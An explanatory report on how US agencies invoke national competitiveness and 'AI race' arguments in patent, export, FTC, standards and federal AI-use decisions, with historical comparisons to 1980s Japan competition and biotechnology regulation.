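# National Competitiveness Arguments in Agency Decisions on AI

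## What is a national competitiveness argument, and what kinds of decision do agencies make?

In December 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices and unfair competition, issued an order about Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool. The first sentence of the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* describes steps President Trump had taken so that the United States could "win the race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", and the order discusses Rytr and the consumer protection law later. Other agencies introduce their work on AI in the same way. The Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page mentions the race before the department's patent office and standards institute.

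A national competitiveness argument is a claim that an agency should decide a certain way because the country's standing in AI against its rivals depends on it. Race framing is the form of that argument that describes AI as a contest between states with a winner, usually the United States against China. An official can also argue from competitiveness without describing a race, for example by warning that slow patent examination drives inventors abroad. That warning can be right even if no country ever wins at AI.

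Two White House documents made the framing of AI as a race official US policy in 2025. Executive Order 14179, from January, made US dominance in AI a federal goal. The AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race", followed in July and assigned AI tasks to individual agencies. Politicians in both parties use this language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell on the need to beat China.

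Some writers reject the premise that countries are racing to build advanced AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the objection that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to build general AI is between companies, most of them American. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that China does not obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, though it may feel forced to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Public behavior is weak evidence of what a secretive government intends, so the question remains open, and agency staff such as patent examiners and consumer protection lawyers have no special means of settling it.

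On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order binds federal agencies and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Agency documents issued after the order may therefore use "super intelligence", or "SI", for the same technology.

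### Three claims that travel together

The Action Plan's introduction says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". *Noteworthy* (2025), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reprints the introduction with comments from CNAS researchers. The government's *AI Action Plan* website repeats the line but replaces "military" with "security". Both versions combine several claims about what the leading country would gain.

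The economic claim is that the leading country's companies will sell more and its workers will earn more. The military claim is that its armed forces and intelligence services will have better tools than a rival's. These goals can conflict. For example, selling advanced chips abroad brings in revenue but may also strengthen a foreign army.

The remaining claim is that a leading country can set safer terms for everyone. The Action Plan's sentence covers setting the world's standards, but not making them safe. President Biden came closer in his farewell address of January 2025, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, when he warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats and insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. The argument works only if the leader has safer terms to offer and other countries accept them. An agency that drops a safeguard in the name of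 leadership can still appeal to money or military strength, but it has undercut its own case for safer terms. It is also doubtful that other countries would accept those terms. Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS sees a tension between calling for "dominance" and asking allies to build on American technology, because foreign governments already worry about depending on US cloud providers.

A related idea often takes the place of a description of the safer terms. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), which analyzes congressional hearings from 2023 and 2024, uses "AI nationalism" partly for rhetoric in which the technology upholds a nation's ideals and values. On that view, American AI is better for the world because it is American, so the terms need no further explanation.

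### Where an agency's power comes from

An administrative agency is a government body that carries out programs Congress has created by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains that Congress delegates power to agencies because they have technical expertise and can fill in details, and that Congress can later narrow that power, repeal what the agency did or cut off its funding. The more precise the statute, the less room the agency has to pursue its own aims. An agency may therefore consider only the factors its statute allows, and only some agencies' statutes allow them to consider the country's position in AI.

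Agencies act in several forms, which differ in how far they bind people and in how much explaining they require.

A binding rule has the force of a statute. Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law that governs most agency action, an agency normally publishes a proposal and takes public comments, typically for at least 30 days. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose and answers to the comments. This process leaves a fuller record of the agency's reasons than other kinds of decision do. The Congressional Research Service notes exceptions to it, including for military and foreign affairs functions. A court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or that exceeds the agency's authority.

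Guidance is an agency's statement of how it reads the law or intends to use its discretion. It needs no public comment, and the agency can withdraw it as quickly as it issued it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes guidance as generally not binding, with some dispute about interpretations of law, and reports the complaint that companies feel pressure to obey it anyway. For example, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* disclaim any change to the substance of patent law, but they set the policies and procedures that examiners are to follow, so they can still affect an inventor's application.

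An adjudicated order decides the rights of particular parties on particular facts. *Informal Administrative Adjudication* (Harrington and Sheffner, 2021) distinguishes formal proceedings, which resemble a trial and must end in findings and conclusions, from informal ones, which make up the vast majority. The APA requires little of informal proceedings beyond basics such as telling people why the agency denied their request. An order binds only its parties, but it also signals how the agency will treat the next case, so other AI companies had reason to read the Rytr order.

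A license decision gives or refuses one applicant permission to do something, and the APA classes it as a kind of order. The APA's basic duty to explain applies to denials, so an agency can approve a license with very little explanation. Export licenses are exempt even from that duty. A provision in Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the APA's requirements on public comment, explaining denials and court review. Most of the remaining duties are to Congress. Two committees must receive advance notice of any proposed change to the export regulations, with its rationale, and Congress must receive a yearly report that covers the effect of controls on US technological leadership. Officials can also volunteer reasons. When the Department of Commerce announced that it had authorized exports of advanced chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates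 and Saudi Arabia, it said the approvals would "promote continued American AI dominance".

Finally, a voluntary standard is a shared method for doing or measuring something. It isn't binding by itself, but companies adopt it because customers, insurers or other agencies expect them to, and it can acquire legal weight later. The Action Plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to publish guidelines that help federal agencies test whether AI systems comply with existing law. A change to a voluntary document can therefore have wide effects, even though its writers have no general duty to justify it.

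### Five kinds of body and what they may consider

| Field | US body | What it may lawfully consider | Safety duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | USPTO | Whether an invention is of a kind the law covers, useful, new, not obvious and properly described | No general duty |
| Copyright | Copyright Office | Whether a work qualifies for registration; when advising Congress, how copyright law works and should change | None |
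| Trade | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department | National security and foreign policy, with effects on the economy and on US technological leadership | Yes, for listed harms such as weapons proliferation and terrorism |
| Competition | FTC | Unfair or deceptive practices, unfair methods of competition, and the public interest | Yes, for injury to consumers |
| Standards | NIST | Measurement, testing and technical quality, including risk | A duty to write voluntary guidance on AI risk, with no power to forbid anything |

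The patent entry needs a qualification about safety. In *Application of William L. Hartop, Jr., and Edward P. Brandes*, an appeal over a new therapeutic composition, the judges rejected the Patent Office's belief that it had a "statutory duty" to demand proof of safety in humans. Getting that proof would have started with the Food and Drug Administration and taken a long time. Safety can still matter under the requirement that an invention be useful, and the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals considered a drug's safety under that requirement in *Application of William C. Anthony* (1969). In any case, a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using an invention, not permission to sell a dangerous product.

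Under the FTC's test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits "to consumers or to competition". Competition here means rivalry between businesses in a market, so an argument about rivalry between nations would have to rest on something else, most likely the "public interest". The FTC points out in the Rytr order that courts allow it broad discretion in assessing the public interest.

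Trade is the exception in the table because Congress wrote competitiveness into the law. Under the export control statute, national security requires the United States to keep its lead in science and technology, and this lead requires Americans to be competitive in global markets. The effect of controls on that lead and on competitiveness "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis". The statute also directs the government to restrict exports that would help spread weapons of mass destruction, assist terrorism or disrupt critical infrastructure, and to protect human rights as part of foreign policy. BIS must therefore consider both competitiveness and certain harms, but the statute doesn't rank them, so whoever runs the bureau has a lot of discretion.

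The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. NIST is not a regulator and can't order companies to follow the framework.

### Ground and backdrop

Suppose an export office writes, "America must win the AI race. We approve this license because the chips fall below the performance limit in our rules." The approval would stand without the first sentence. The second sentence gives the ground, meaning a reason on which the decision legally rests. The first is backdrop, meaning competitiveness language that accompanies a decision resting on something else. If the office had approved the license because a refusal would send the customer to a Chinese supplier, competitiveness would have been the ground.

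The distinction has a legal root in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had approved a utility company's reorganization on condition that its managers surrender, at cost plus 4 percent interest, preferred stock they had bought while the plans were pending. Other holders of the same stock could convert theirs into shares of the new company. The SEC found no fraud and said it was only applying principles of fairness that courts had already established, but the Supreme Court found that courts had established no such rule. The SEC also defended the order by citing its own long experience with reorganizations. That might have been a good reason, but the SEC hadn't relied on it when it made the decision, so the Court did not let the order stand. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*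 points out that this treatment is unusual, since courts regularly uphold acts of Congress and lower-court judgments for reasons that Congress and the lower courts did not give.

An agency that bases a decision on competitiveness therefore takes a risk, because its statute has to permit that reason. BIS can cite statutory text that does, but a patent examiner who allowed an obvious invention because China was ahead in the field could not.

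The legal ground for a decision can still differ from the motive behind it. Competitiveness language that plays no part in the legal justification may explain why officials reopened a file, and officials who care mainly about beating China can usually find a conventional reason to write down. The test also works less well when agencies have less of a duty to give reasons. A final rule comes with pages of explanation, but a standards body can delete a paragraph from a voluntary document without explanation, and an export license may come with only a press release.

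### Safety and security

Officials often use "safety" and "security" interchangeably. Safety means protecting people from harm that AI causes, whether the system fails, deceives its users or escapes human control, or someone misuses it. Security means protecting a country and its assets from hostile actors, for example by keeping a rival from stealing a model or buying chips for its army. The two overlap where a model could help someone build a weapon. Elsewhere they differ. For example, an export ban may keep a chip out of a foreign laboratory, but it does not protect people at home from a defective system running on the same chip.

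The Action Plan treats them differently, at least in its wording. In the introduction that CNAS reprints, the government must "prevent" malicious actors from misusing or stealing advanced technology, but need only "monitor" for emerging and unforeseen risks. Competitiveness arguments tend to favor the first task, because the country loses its lead when a rival steals its technology, but not when a consumer is misled.

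That tendency has limits, because the same plan also treats the wish to stay ahead as an argument for safety research. It recommends federal research on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), on controlling AI systems, and on making them robust against attack. The reason given in AGORA's copy is that the United States will be better able to use AI in high-stakes national security work if it understands the systems.

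## Did agencies argue from competitiveness before AI?

US officials argued from competitiveness long before AI, and in the 1980s the rival was usually Japan. In June 1983 President Reagan created the President's Commission on Industrial Competitiveness, chaired by Hewlett-Packard president John Young. Young summarized its report, *Global Competition* (1985), as calling for better technology, cheaper capital, a more skilled workforce and more attention to trade. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Presidential panel tells how US can help industry meet world competition*, he said that Japan and its neighbors had "created a new standard" for judging American competitiveness. The basic reasoning was that Americans must earn their high wages in the world market, according to a text that draws on the report and was posted online by the nonprofit Knowledge Ecology International.

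The commission could only advise, but Congress acted on similar worries and had already started with the patent courts. Before 1982, regional courts heard appeals in patent lawsuits and read the law differently, so the result could depend on where a company sued. Congress moved these appeals to a new national court, the Federal Circuit. *The Federal Circuit at Thirty* traces the change to the recession of the 1970s and to fears that inconsistent rulings were discouraging research. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent Law and Innovation* describes the official aim more narrowly, as predictable and uniform patent law, and adds that a number of commentators believe the court made patents more valuable to US industry. Senator Max Baucus had wanted Congress to try clarifying patent law before creating a specialist court.

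Companies feared that antitrust law would punish them for doing research together, so in 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning without any inquiry into their effects. Under the Act, courts must instead judge a joint research venture by whether it is reasonable, considering its effects on competition. If companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC of their venture and later lose an antitrust suit over it, they pay the plaintiff's actual damages instead of the usual triple damages.

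Both houses passed the law unanimously. In 1993 Congress amended it and named US competitiveness in world markets as a purpose. Congress also conceded that companies may have "mistakenly perceived" antitrust law as a barrier to such ventures, so the law may have reassured companies more than it removed an actual obstacle.

Unlike Congress, an agency can pursue competitiveness as a goal only if a statute allows it, so biotechnology is a closer comparison with AI.

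### Biotechnology and the White House

By the early 1980s scientists could move genes between species, and companies wanted to sell the results as drugs, crops and microbes, but nobody was sure which laws applied. The companies, which faced strong foreign competition and high research costs, warned Washington that they were sinking into "regulatory quicksand", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies 'flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*. A White House working group started on the problem in 1984.

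The result was the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which called for agencies to regulate engineered products under existing laws, according to each product's use. The working group argued that these laws were mostly adequate and would protect the public sooner than new legislation could. It also wanted enough flexibility "to avoid impeding the growth of an infant industry". However, the framework did add requirements for certain microbes.

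The White House stated the economic aim more directly. In its announcement (Reagan Library, 1986), it called the United States "the world leader in biotechnology" and said that the framework would promote competitiveness abroad. Agencies still based their actions under the framework on existing safety laws, but the wish to protect the industry affected how the White House wanted them to use those laws.

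In 1989, President George H. W. Bush set up the Council on Competitiveness under Vice President Dan Quayle. (Young had founded a private group with the same name.) The council's job was to minimize the burden of regulation and encourage American competitiveness, according to *Biotechnology Regulation* (1992), a letter from GAO, Congress's auditors. From June 1990 it also settled disputes over White House reviews of agencies' rules. It had a working group on biotechnology.

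The working group helped draft a policy that the White House published in the Federal Register (1992) that February. The policy directed agencies to use their discretion to oversee a release of engineered organisms only if the risk was "unreasonable", meaning that reducing it was worth more than the added oversight would cost. Agencies were also to look at the product and its environment, and not to treat genetic engineering as a danger in itself. This second instruction had scientific support, since the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had concluded in 1989 that genetically modified organisms were not inherently riskier than others. But biology can't settle how much money a given reduction in risk is worth. The cost test was a policy choice, and it favored companies whenever the risk was hard to measure.

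The council worked largely out of public view. Between February and April 1992, the White House repeatedly refused GAO's requests to interview the council's staff and see drafts. Officials elsewhere told GAO that the final policy included most of the comments from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### The FDA's policy on engineered foods

On May 26, 1992, Quayle announced the Food and Drug Administration's policy on genetically engineered foods. He said the United States led the world in biotechnology and the government wanted to "keep it that way", according to *U.S. GMO Policy is Legacy of Vice President Dan Quayle* by U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that opposes the policy. He also promised that "we will not compromise safety one bit", according to a HuffPost opinion piece.

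The FDA had to decide how its law applied to these foods. Companies need approval before they sell a new food additive, and usually have to show a "reasonable certainty of no harm". Whole foods need no approval. For example, James Maryanski, who coordinated the policy, said in a 2006 FDA oral history interview that nobody had to ask the agency before selling the first kiwis in the United States. An engineered tomato is a whole food with something new in it, so either rule could apply.

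The FDA chose to presume that most engineered foods were "generally recognized as safe", a category exempt from additive approval. Companies would use FDA flowcharts to judge for themselves whether a new variety qualified, and could consult the agency voluntarily. Pelletier (2005), in *Science, Law, and Politics in the Food and Drug Administration's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy*, points out that inserting a gene can change a plant in unintended ways, and that nobody knew whether this happened more often than in ordinary breeding. The FDA also admitted that it had no practical way to predict whether a new protein would cause allergies. Pelletier concludes that science alone couldn't have determined the policy. The FDA could have kept the foods off the market until better tests existed, required full additive approval, or regulated them exactly like other foods. It chose a policy near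 the permissive end, for reasons that he describes as partly legal, economic and political.

Some FDA staff objected during work on the policy. Linda Kahl, a compliance officer, complained in January 1992 that her superiors were trying to "fit a square peg into a round hole" by insisting that genetic engineering and traditional breeding were the same, according to MetroActive. She added that the agency's technical experts thought the two led to different risks. In a memo quoted in a report republished by IATP, a farm policy institute, microbiologist Louis Pribyl described the claim that engineering had no worrying unintended effects as "industry's pet idea." In another passage from the memos, reported by The New York Times, a staff member accused the agency of siding with industry over consumers.

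The same memos are less damning when read at length. Kahl also wrote that "for all we know, the risks may be lower" for engineered foods, and Pribyl and others accepted that the unintended effects might be no worse than those of ordinary breeding. They objected that the FDA didn't have the data to dismiss the question. Maryanski recalled that Kahl later became one of the policy's chief architects and that by the end "everybody was comfortable" with it. Maryanski was defending his own work, but Kahl's later role counts against the idea that the agency just overruled its scientists.

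The timing suggests that competitiveness had less to do with this than Quayle's speech implies. The FDA had already announced in December 1984, more than four years before Quayle's council existed, that it would treat engineered products no differently from others. When the council published a white paper on biotechnology, Henry Miller, the director of the FDA's biotechnology office, said that it endorsed "FDA's existing policies", according to BioWorld. *Another rejection of Quayle* (Herbst, 1993) reports that FDA Commissioner David Kessler told Congress in 1993 that the food policy did not carry the council's legacy. By then, however, Quayle was out of office and Kessler had good reason to distance himself.

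The FDA left unintended effects mostly to company judgment and to enforcement after sale, which was narrower oversight than additive approval. The White House tied that choice to American leadership, so competitiveness was probably part of the motive. But the FDA itself defended the policy on scientific and legal grounds, and the memos show staff worrying about weak evidence and industry influence, not about orders to compete with Japan.

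The policy's results were mixed too. One company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans meant for animal feed. Following the FDA's guidance on allergens, it found that people with nut allergies reacted to the new protein, and it dropped the product. Maryanski cited this as proof that the process worked. As far as the FDA knew, every engineered food that companies had deliberately put on the market had gone through the voluntary consultation. But in 2001 the agency proposed requiring companies to notify it before sale, partly because it had come to believe that genetic engineering was more likely than traditional breeding to cause unintended changes. Pelletier calls this a reversal of the 1992 position.

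### What the court decided

The Alliance for Bio-Integrity, scientists and religious groups sued the FDA over the policy. A federal district court in Washington dismissed the case, *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala*, on September 29, 2000. According to the agency's summary, FDA (2000), the court held that the policy was not a binding rule and so needed no public comment. It also deferred to the FDA's view that engineered foods as a class need no approval as additives. On labels, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly found that the FDA had not been "arbitrary and capricious" in concluding that the foods did not differ materially from others, according to a press report republished by IATP.

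In these rulings, the judge asked whether the FDA had stayed within its statute and had a reasonable basis for its choice. None of them dealt with whether the White House had pushed the agency toward a weaker policy. Maryanski said the FDA's lawyers welcomed the critical memos because they showed that the agency had considered different opinions.

The public might never have seen those memos if a member of Congress had not asked for everything the FDA had on biotechnology, a request that nobody makes for most guidance. The FDA handed over 40,000 pages, including Maryanski's desk calendar. Kahl had organized the files, which later became most of the agency's record in the lawsuit, and the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the memos from that record.

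Competitiveness language also continued after Quayle's council ended. In a rule on engineered microbes proposed under President Clinton, EPA (1994) recognized the importance of keeping America's "competitive advantage" in biotechnology. Yet the rule set up federal oversight of those microbes, and the EPA argued that regulation could help competitiveness as well as hurt it, because companies need the public to accept their products.

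### Do nations compete at all?

In *Competitiveness: A Dangerous Obsession*, published in Foreign Affairs in 1994, the economist Paul Krugman argued that the whole debate rested on a mistake. He criticized Clinton's comparison of a nation to a big corporation in the global marketplace. A corporation that can't pay its workers and suppliers goes out of business, but a country doesn't. Coke and Pepsi are rivals that buy hardly anything from each other, so one's success tends to come at the other's expense. The United States and Japan are also each other's customers. If Japan becomes more productive, Americans may get cheaper imports and a richer market for their exports.

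Krugman also tested whether foreign competition was making Americans poorer. If it were, they would have to give up more exports to pay for the same imports, and the purchasing power of their output would grow more slowly than the output itself. From 1973 to 1990, output per hour grew by 0.73 percent a year and its purchasing power by 0.65 percent. Almost all of the slowdown in living standards therefore came from slow productivity growth at home. He warned that the obsession with competitiveness could waste public money, start trade wars and distort policy in fields that have little to do with trade, such as health care.

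Several of the people Krugman had criticized replied in the same journal later that year. Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade official, argued that countries do compete for particular high-wage industries. When a foreign airline orders large jets, for example, either American or European workers will build them. Lester Thurow, an economist at MIT, argued that it matters which industries a country has, and that foreign rivals can push domestic companies to become more productive. Stephen Cohen of Berkeley defended competitiveness as a judgment based on several indicators, much as Young's commission had used it. Krugman answered that his critics were still making arithmetic errors. He had already pointed out that the US industries with the highest value added per worker included cigarettes and oil refining, neither of which was considered an industry of the future.

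Krugman is more convincing about national living standards, though Prestowitz is right that a particular industry can lose to a foreign one. Krugman's objection to competitiveness arguments is much weaker against the military case for AI leadership. He accepted that countries compete for status and power, and while a rival's better cars can make its customers richer, its better weapons don't make anyone else safer. Agencies therefore need to answer his objection mainly when they invoke an AI race to promise prosperity.

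### AI leadership becomes a federal aim

In February 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It begins by calling the United States the world leader in AI, as the Reagan White House had done with biotechnology, and makes continued leadership an aim for the whole federal government. The order mentions strategic competitors and foreign adversaries but doesn't name China. The USPTO had issued new guidance on patent eligibility a month before the order.

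The order also asked for several things that later executive orders on AI would treat differently. It told agencies to foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties and privacy. It also told them to reduce barriers to AI, but described the goal as "safe testing and deployment". NIST had 180 days to plan how the government would help develop technical standards for reliable and trustworthy systems. Trust was partly a means to leadership, because people who don't trust a technology are slow to adopt it. The EPA had used the same reasoning for engineered microbes. The order did not tell agencies what to do when a safeguard would build trust but slow deployment.

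## How does a president's goal of AI leadership become an agency decision?

Executive Order 13859 made AI leadership a goal in 2019 and left each agency to pursue it alongside its other duties. Later orders on AI gave agencies more instructions. An executive order is a president's written direction to the executive branch. It can tell officials how to use the powers Congress has given them, but it can't give them new ones. The goal therefore reaches a patent applicant or a chip exporter indirectly, through White House plans, the president's budget office and his appointees, and companies lobby during this process.

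### The orders and the plan

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023). The order opens with AI's potential for "both promise and peril" and lists harms such as fraud, discrimination, disinformation and risks to national security. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial preparedness, to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government, including on their safety tests. He also told NIST to write testing guidelines and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write rules for the government's own use of AI.

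Biden's Executive Order 14110 covered AI safety as well as innovation and competition, the subject of section 5. He told officials to ease immigration for AI experts and to start a pilot program giving researchers access to computing power. He told the USPTO to issue guidance on inventions made with AI's help. He also made responsible innovation one of the order's principles, reasoning that it would allow the United States to lead in AI. An official could therefore cite the order to support a safeguard or faster development.

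Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. This left in place what agencies had already done under the order, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. Trump addressed those measures three days later in Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. White House advisers had to review all agency measures taken under 14110 and identify any that were inconsistent with that policy or an obstacle to it. Agency heads then had to suspend, revise or rescind the measures they identified, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

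An official applying this test asks whether a measure hinders dominance. The order doesn't direct the official to consider what harm the measure prevents, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of the revoked Biden order. Still, an agency head who wanted to keep a safeguard had some grounds for doing so, since the order includes "human flourishing" among its stated purposes and doesn't override any statute.

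The order also called for an action plan within 180 days. The resulting AI Action Plan of July 2025 identified "nearly a hundred Federal actions", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). It grouped them under innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security, and named a lead agency for many of them. For example, it called for a review of the FTC's past orders to find any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and for NIST to revise its framework for managing AI risk. It also called for the government to test advanced models for national security risks. The White House's June 2026 fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), summarized the plan as a call to remove "onerous regulations" that hinder American leadership, which fairly describes one part of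 the plan but omits the testing.

The plan isn't law, so an agency can't cite it in place of a statute. It influences agency decisions because the president has control over agency officials.

Trump cited the goal of American AI leadership in a December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He stressed it again in a June 2026 order on testing advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The goal alone therefore doesn't show whether an agency will add oversight or remove it.

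### What an order can change in a week

The "super intelligence" order is a good test of how much a president can do alone. Trump announced "super intelligence" as the new name for AI at the United Nations on September 22, 2026. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was using it there the next day, according to *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). A week after his speech, Trump signed the order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which is number 14434, according to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026). *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that by October 20, the department had applied the order to emails, speeches, websites and job titles.

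The legal effect was much smaller, because the order gives the new term the law's existing definition of AI and exempts old rules, contracts and grants. According to Stanciuc, the only consultation the order cited was a poll of Trump's social media followers. Hendrix connects the renaming to the president's wish for dominance and quotes him as saying, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." A president can thus change the framing of agency documents within days, but takes longer to change the grounds for agencies' decisions.

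### What companies asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the Action Plan should contain. It wanted policies that would sustain and enhance America's AI dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, so a company that replied with arguments about China was partly answering the question it had been asked. The White House received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March.

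In its submission, for example, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake the United States by 2030. The company asked for relief from the growing number of state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. It also wanted faster government purchasing of AI, an export policy that would spread American systems, and freedom to train models on copyrighted works. On copyright, it warned that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use data freely and American ones couldn't.

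The Action Plan opposed burdensome state laws and favored faster government adoption of AI, but it made no recommendation on copyright. Other companies made requests similar to OpenAI's, and many officials already agreed with them, so the overlap between the plan and OpenAI's requests doesn't show that OpenAI changed anyone's mind. Not every company used the AI race to argue for less oversight. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wanted tighter chip export controls and government testing of models for national security risks, and the plan included versions of both.

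Unlike an agency making a binding rule, the White House didn't have to answer the comments. The record therefore shows what people asked for but not why officials accepted or ignored it.

### The budget office and the appointees

OMB has several ways of pressing agencies to follow a plan. It prepares the president's budget, so it may propose less money for an agency that ignores the plan. Its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews agencies' important draft rules before publication. In February 2025 Trump extended this review to commissions such as the FTC, which had mostly been exempt. The Action Plan also put OMB in charge of working with every agency to find rules and guidance that unnecessarily hinder AI.

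OMB can also write instructions itself. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law journal article, calls OMB's AI memos "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into structures and procedures. For example, an agency's AI officer can act on a list of required tests much more easily than on a broad goal like "dominance".

Appointees make the final decisions. The heads of the USPTO, BIS and NIST all work within the Commerce Department, and presidents could already dismiss them. The FTC's five commissioners, by contrast, served seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Biden's order reflected that independence by only encouraging the FTC to consider using its powers to protect competition and consumers in the AI market.

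### The removal power after *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities and gave none of the reasons for removal listed in the statute. Slaughter sued and won in the district court, relying on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, which held in 1935 that President Roosevelt could not fire an FTC commissioner without one of those reasons.

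On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion starts from the Constitution's grant of executive power to a single president. Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise that power for the president must answer to him, and that they don't unless he can fire them. The Court considered the FTC's work plainly executive because the agency makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The Court also overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

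Justice Sotomayor, in dissent, argued that the ruling upset more than a century of practice, dating to the creation of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887. She also questioned why the rule should not apply to the Federal Reserve, whose governors the Court protected in another case the same day. She and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, suggested that Congress might never have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them.

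The president can probably now fire the members of dozens of commissions without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), which calls this "a powerful tool to impose policy priorities". But the Supreme Court didn't decide whether a president can directly fire lower officials whom agency heads appoint. It also left Trump's attempt to remove the Register of Copyrights to the lower courts, according to IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump's Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026).

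The ruling lets a president dismiss an FTC commissioner who wants to bring a case against an AI company for deceiving its customers, simply because the president thinks the case would slow the industry down. The threat of dismissal may be enough to prevent the case, and it leaves no record. But the ruling didn't make AI leadership a legal ground for FTC decisions. The commission still has to apply the consumer protection and competition laws that Congress passed.

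The June 2026 ruling also came too late to explain what the FTC did in 2025. The Supreme Court had blocked Slaughter's reinstatement while the case was pending, so the president had practical control of the commission long before the ruling.

Congress could still respond by taking powers back from the commissions, or by requiring a minimum number of members or a supermajority before they act. The Congressional Research Service notes that a supermajority rule could force the president's party to win over a commissioner from the other party. That would work only if the commission had such a member, and Trump had fired both Democratic commissioners at the FTC.

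### From M-24-10 to M-25-21

OMB's rules for the government's own AI make it unusually easy to compare two presidents, because one president's staff rewrote the other's list of safeguards. In March 2024 Biden's OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or memo M-24-10. It required minimum practices for AI that affected people's safety or rights, such as systems that help run power grids or decide who receives benefits. Agencies had to comply by December 1, 2024, or stop using the system, as Washington Technology reported in *New White House policy mandates safeguards for federal AI use* (2024). The memo exempted intelligence agencies and national security systems.

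In EO 14179, Trump gave OMB 60 days to make this memo, and a companion memo on buying AI, consistent with the dominance policy. OMB issued M-25-21 ten days late, on April 3, 2025.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI | "High-impact" AI | Merged and renamed; environmental damage no longer listed |
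| Impact assessment | Required | Required | Kept |
| Testing before use | Required, in real-world conditions | Required | Kept |
| Independent review | A separate practice | Part of the impact assessment | Folded in |
| Monitoring during use | Required | Required | Kept |
| Staff training and human oversight | Required | Required | Kept |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups and reduce them | No separate duty; civil rights remain in the definition of high-impact AI | Cut |
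| Consultation | Affected communities and the public | End users and the public | Narrowed |
| Telling people about a decision against them | Required | Not among the listed practices | Cut |
| Human review and appeal | Required | Required | Kept |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Not among the listed practices | Cut |
| Public list of AI uses | Required | Required | Kept |
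| Waivers | Allowed, with public reporting | Allowed, with public reporting | Kept |
| Systems that don't comply | Stop using them after December 1, 2024 | Stop using them; a year to document compliance | Kept, with a new deadline |

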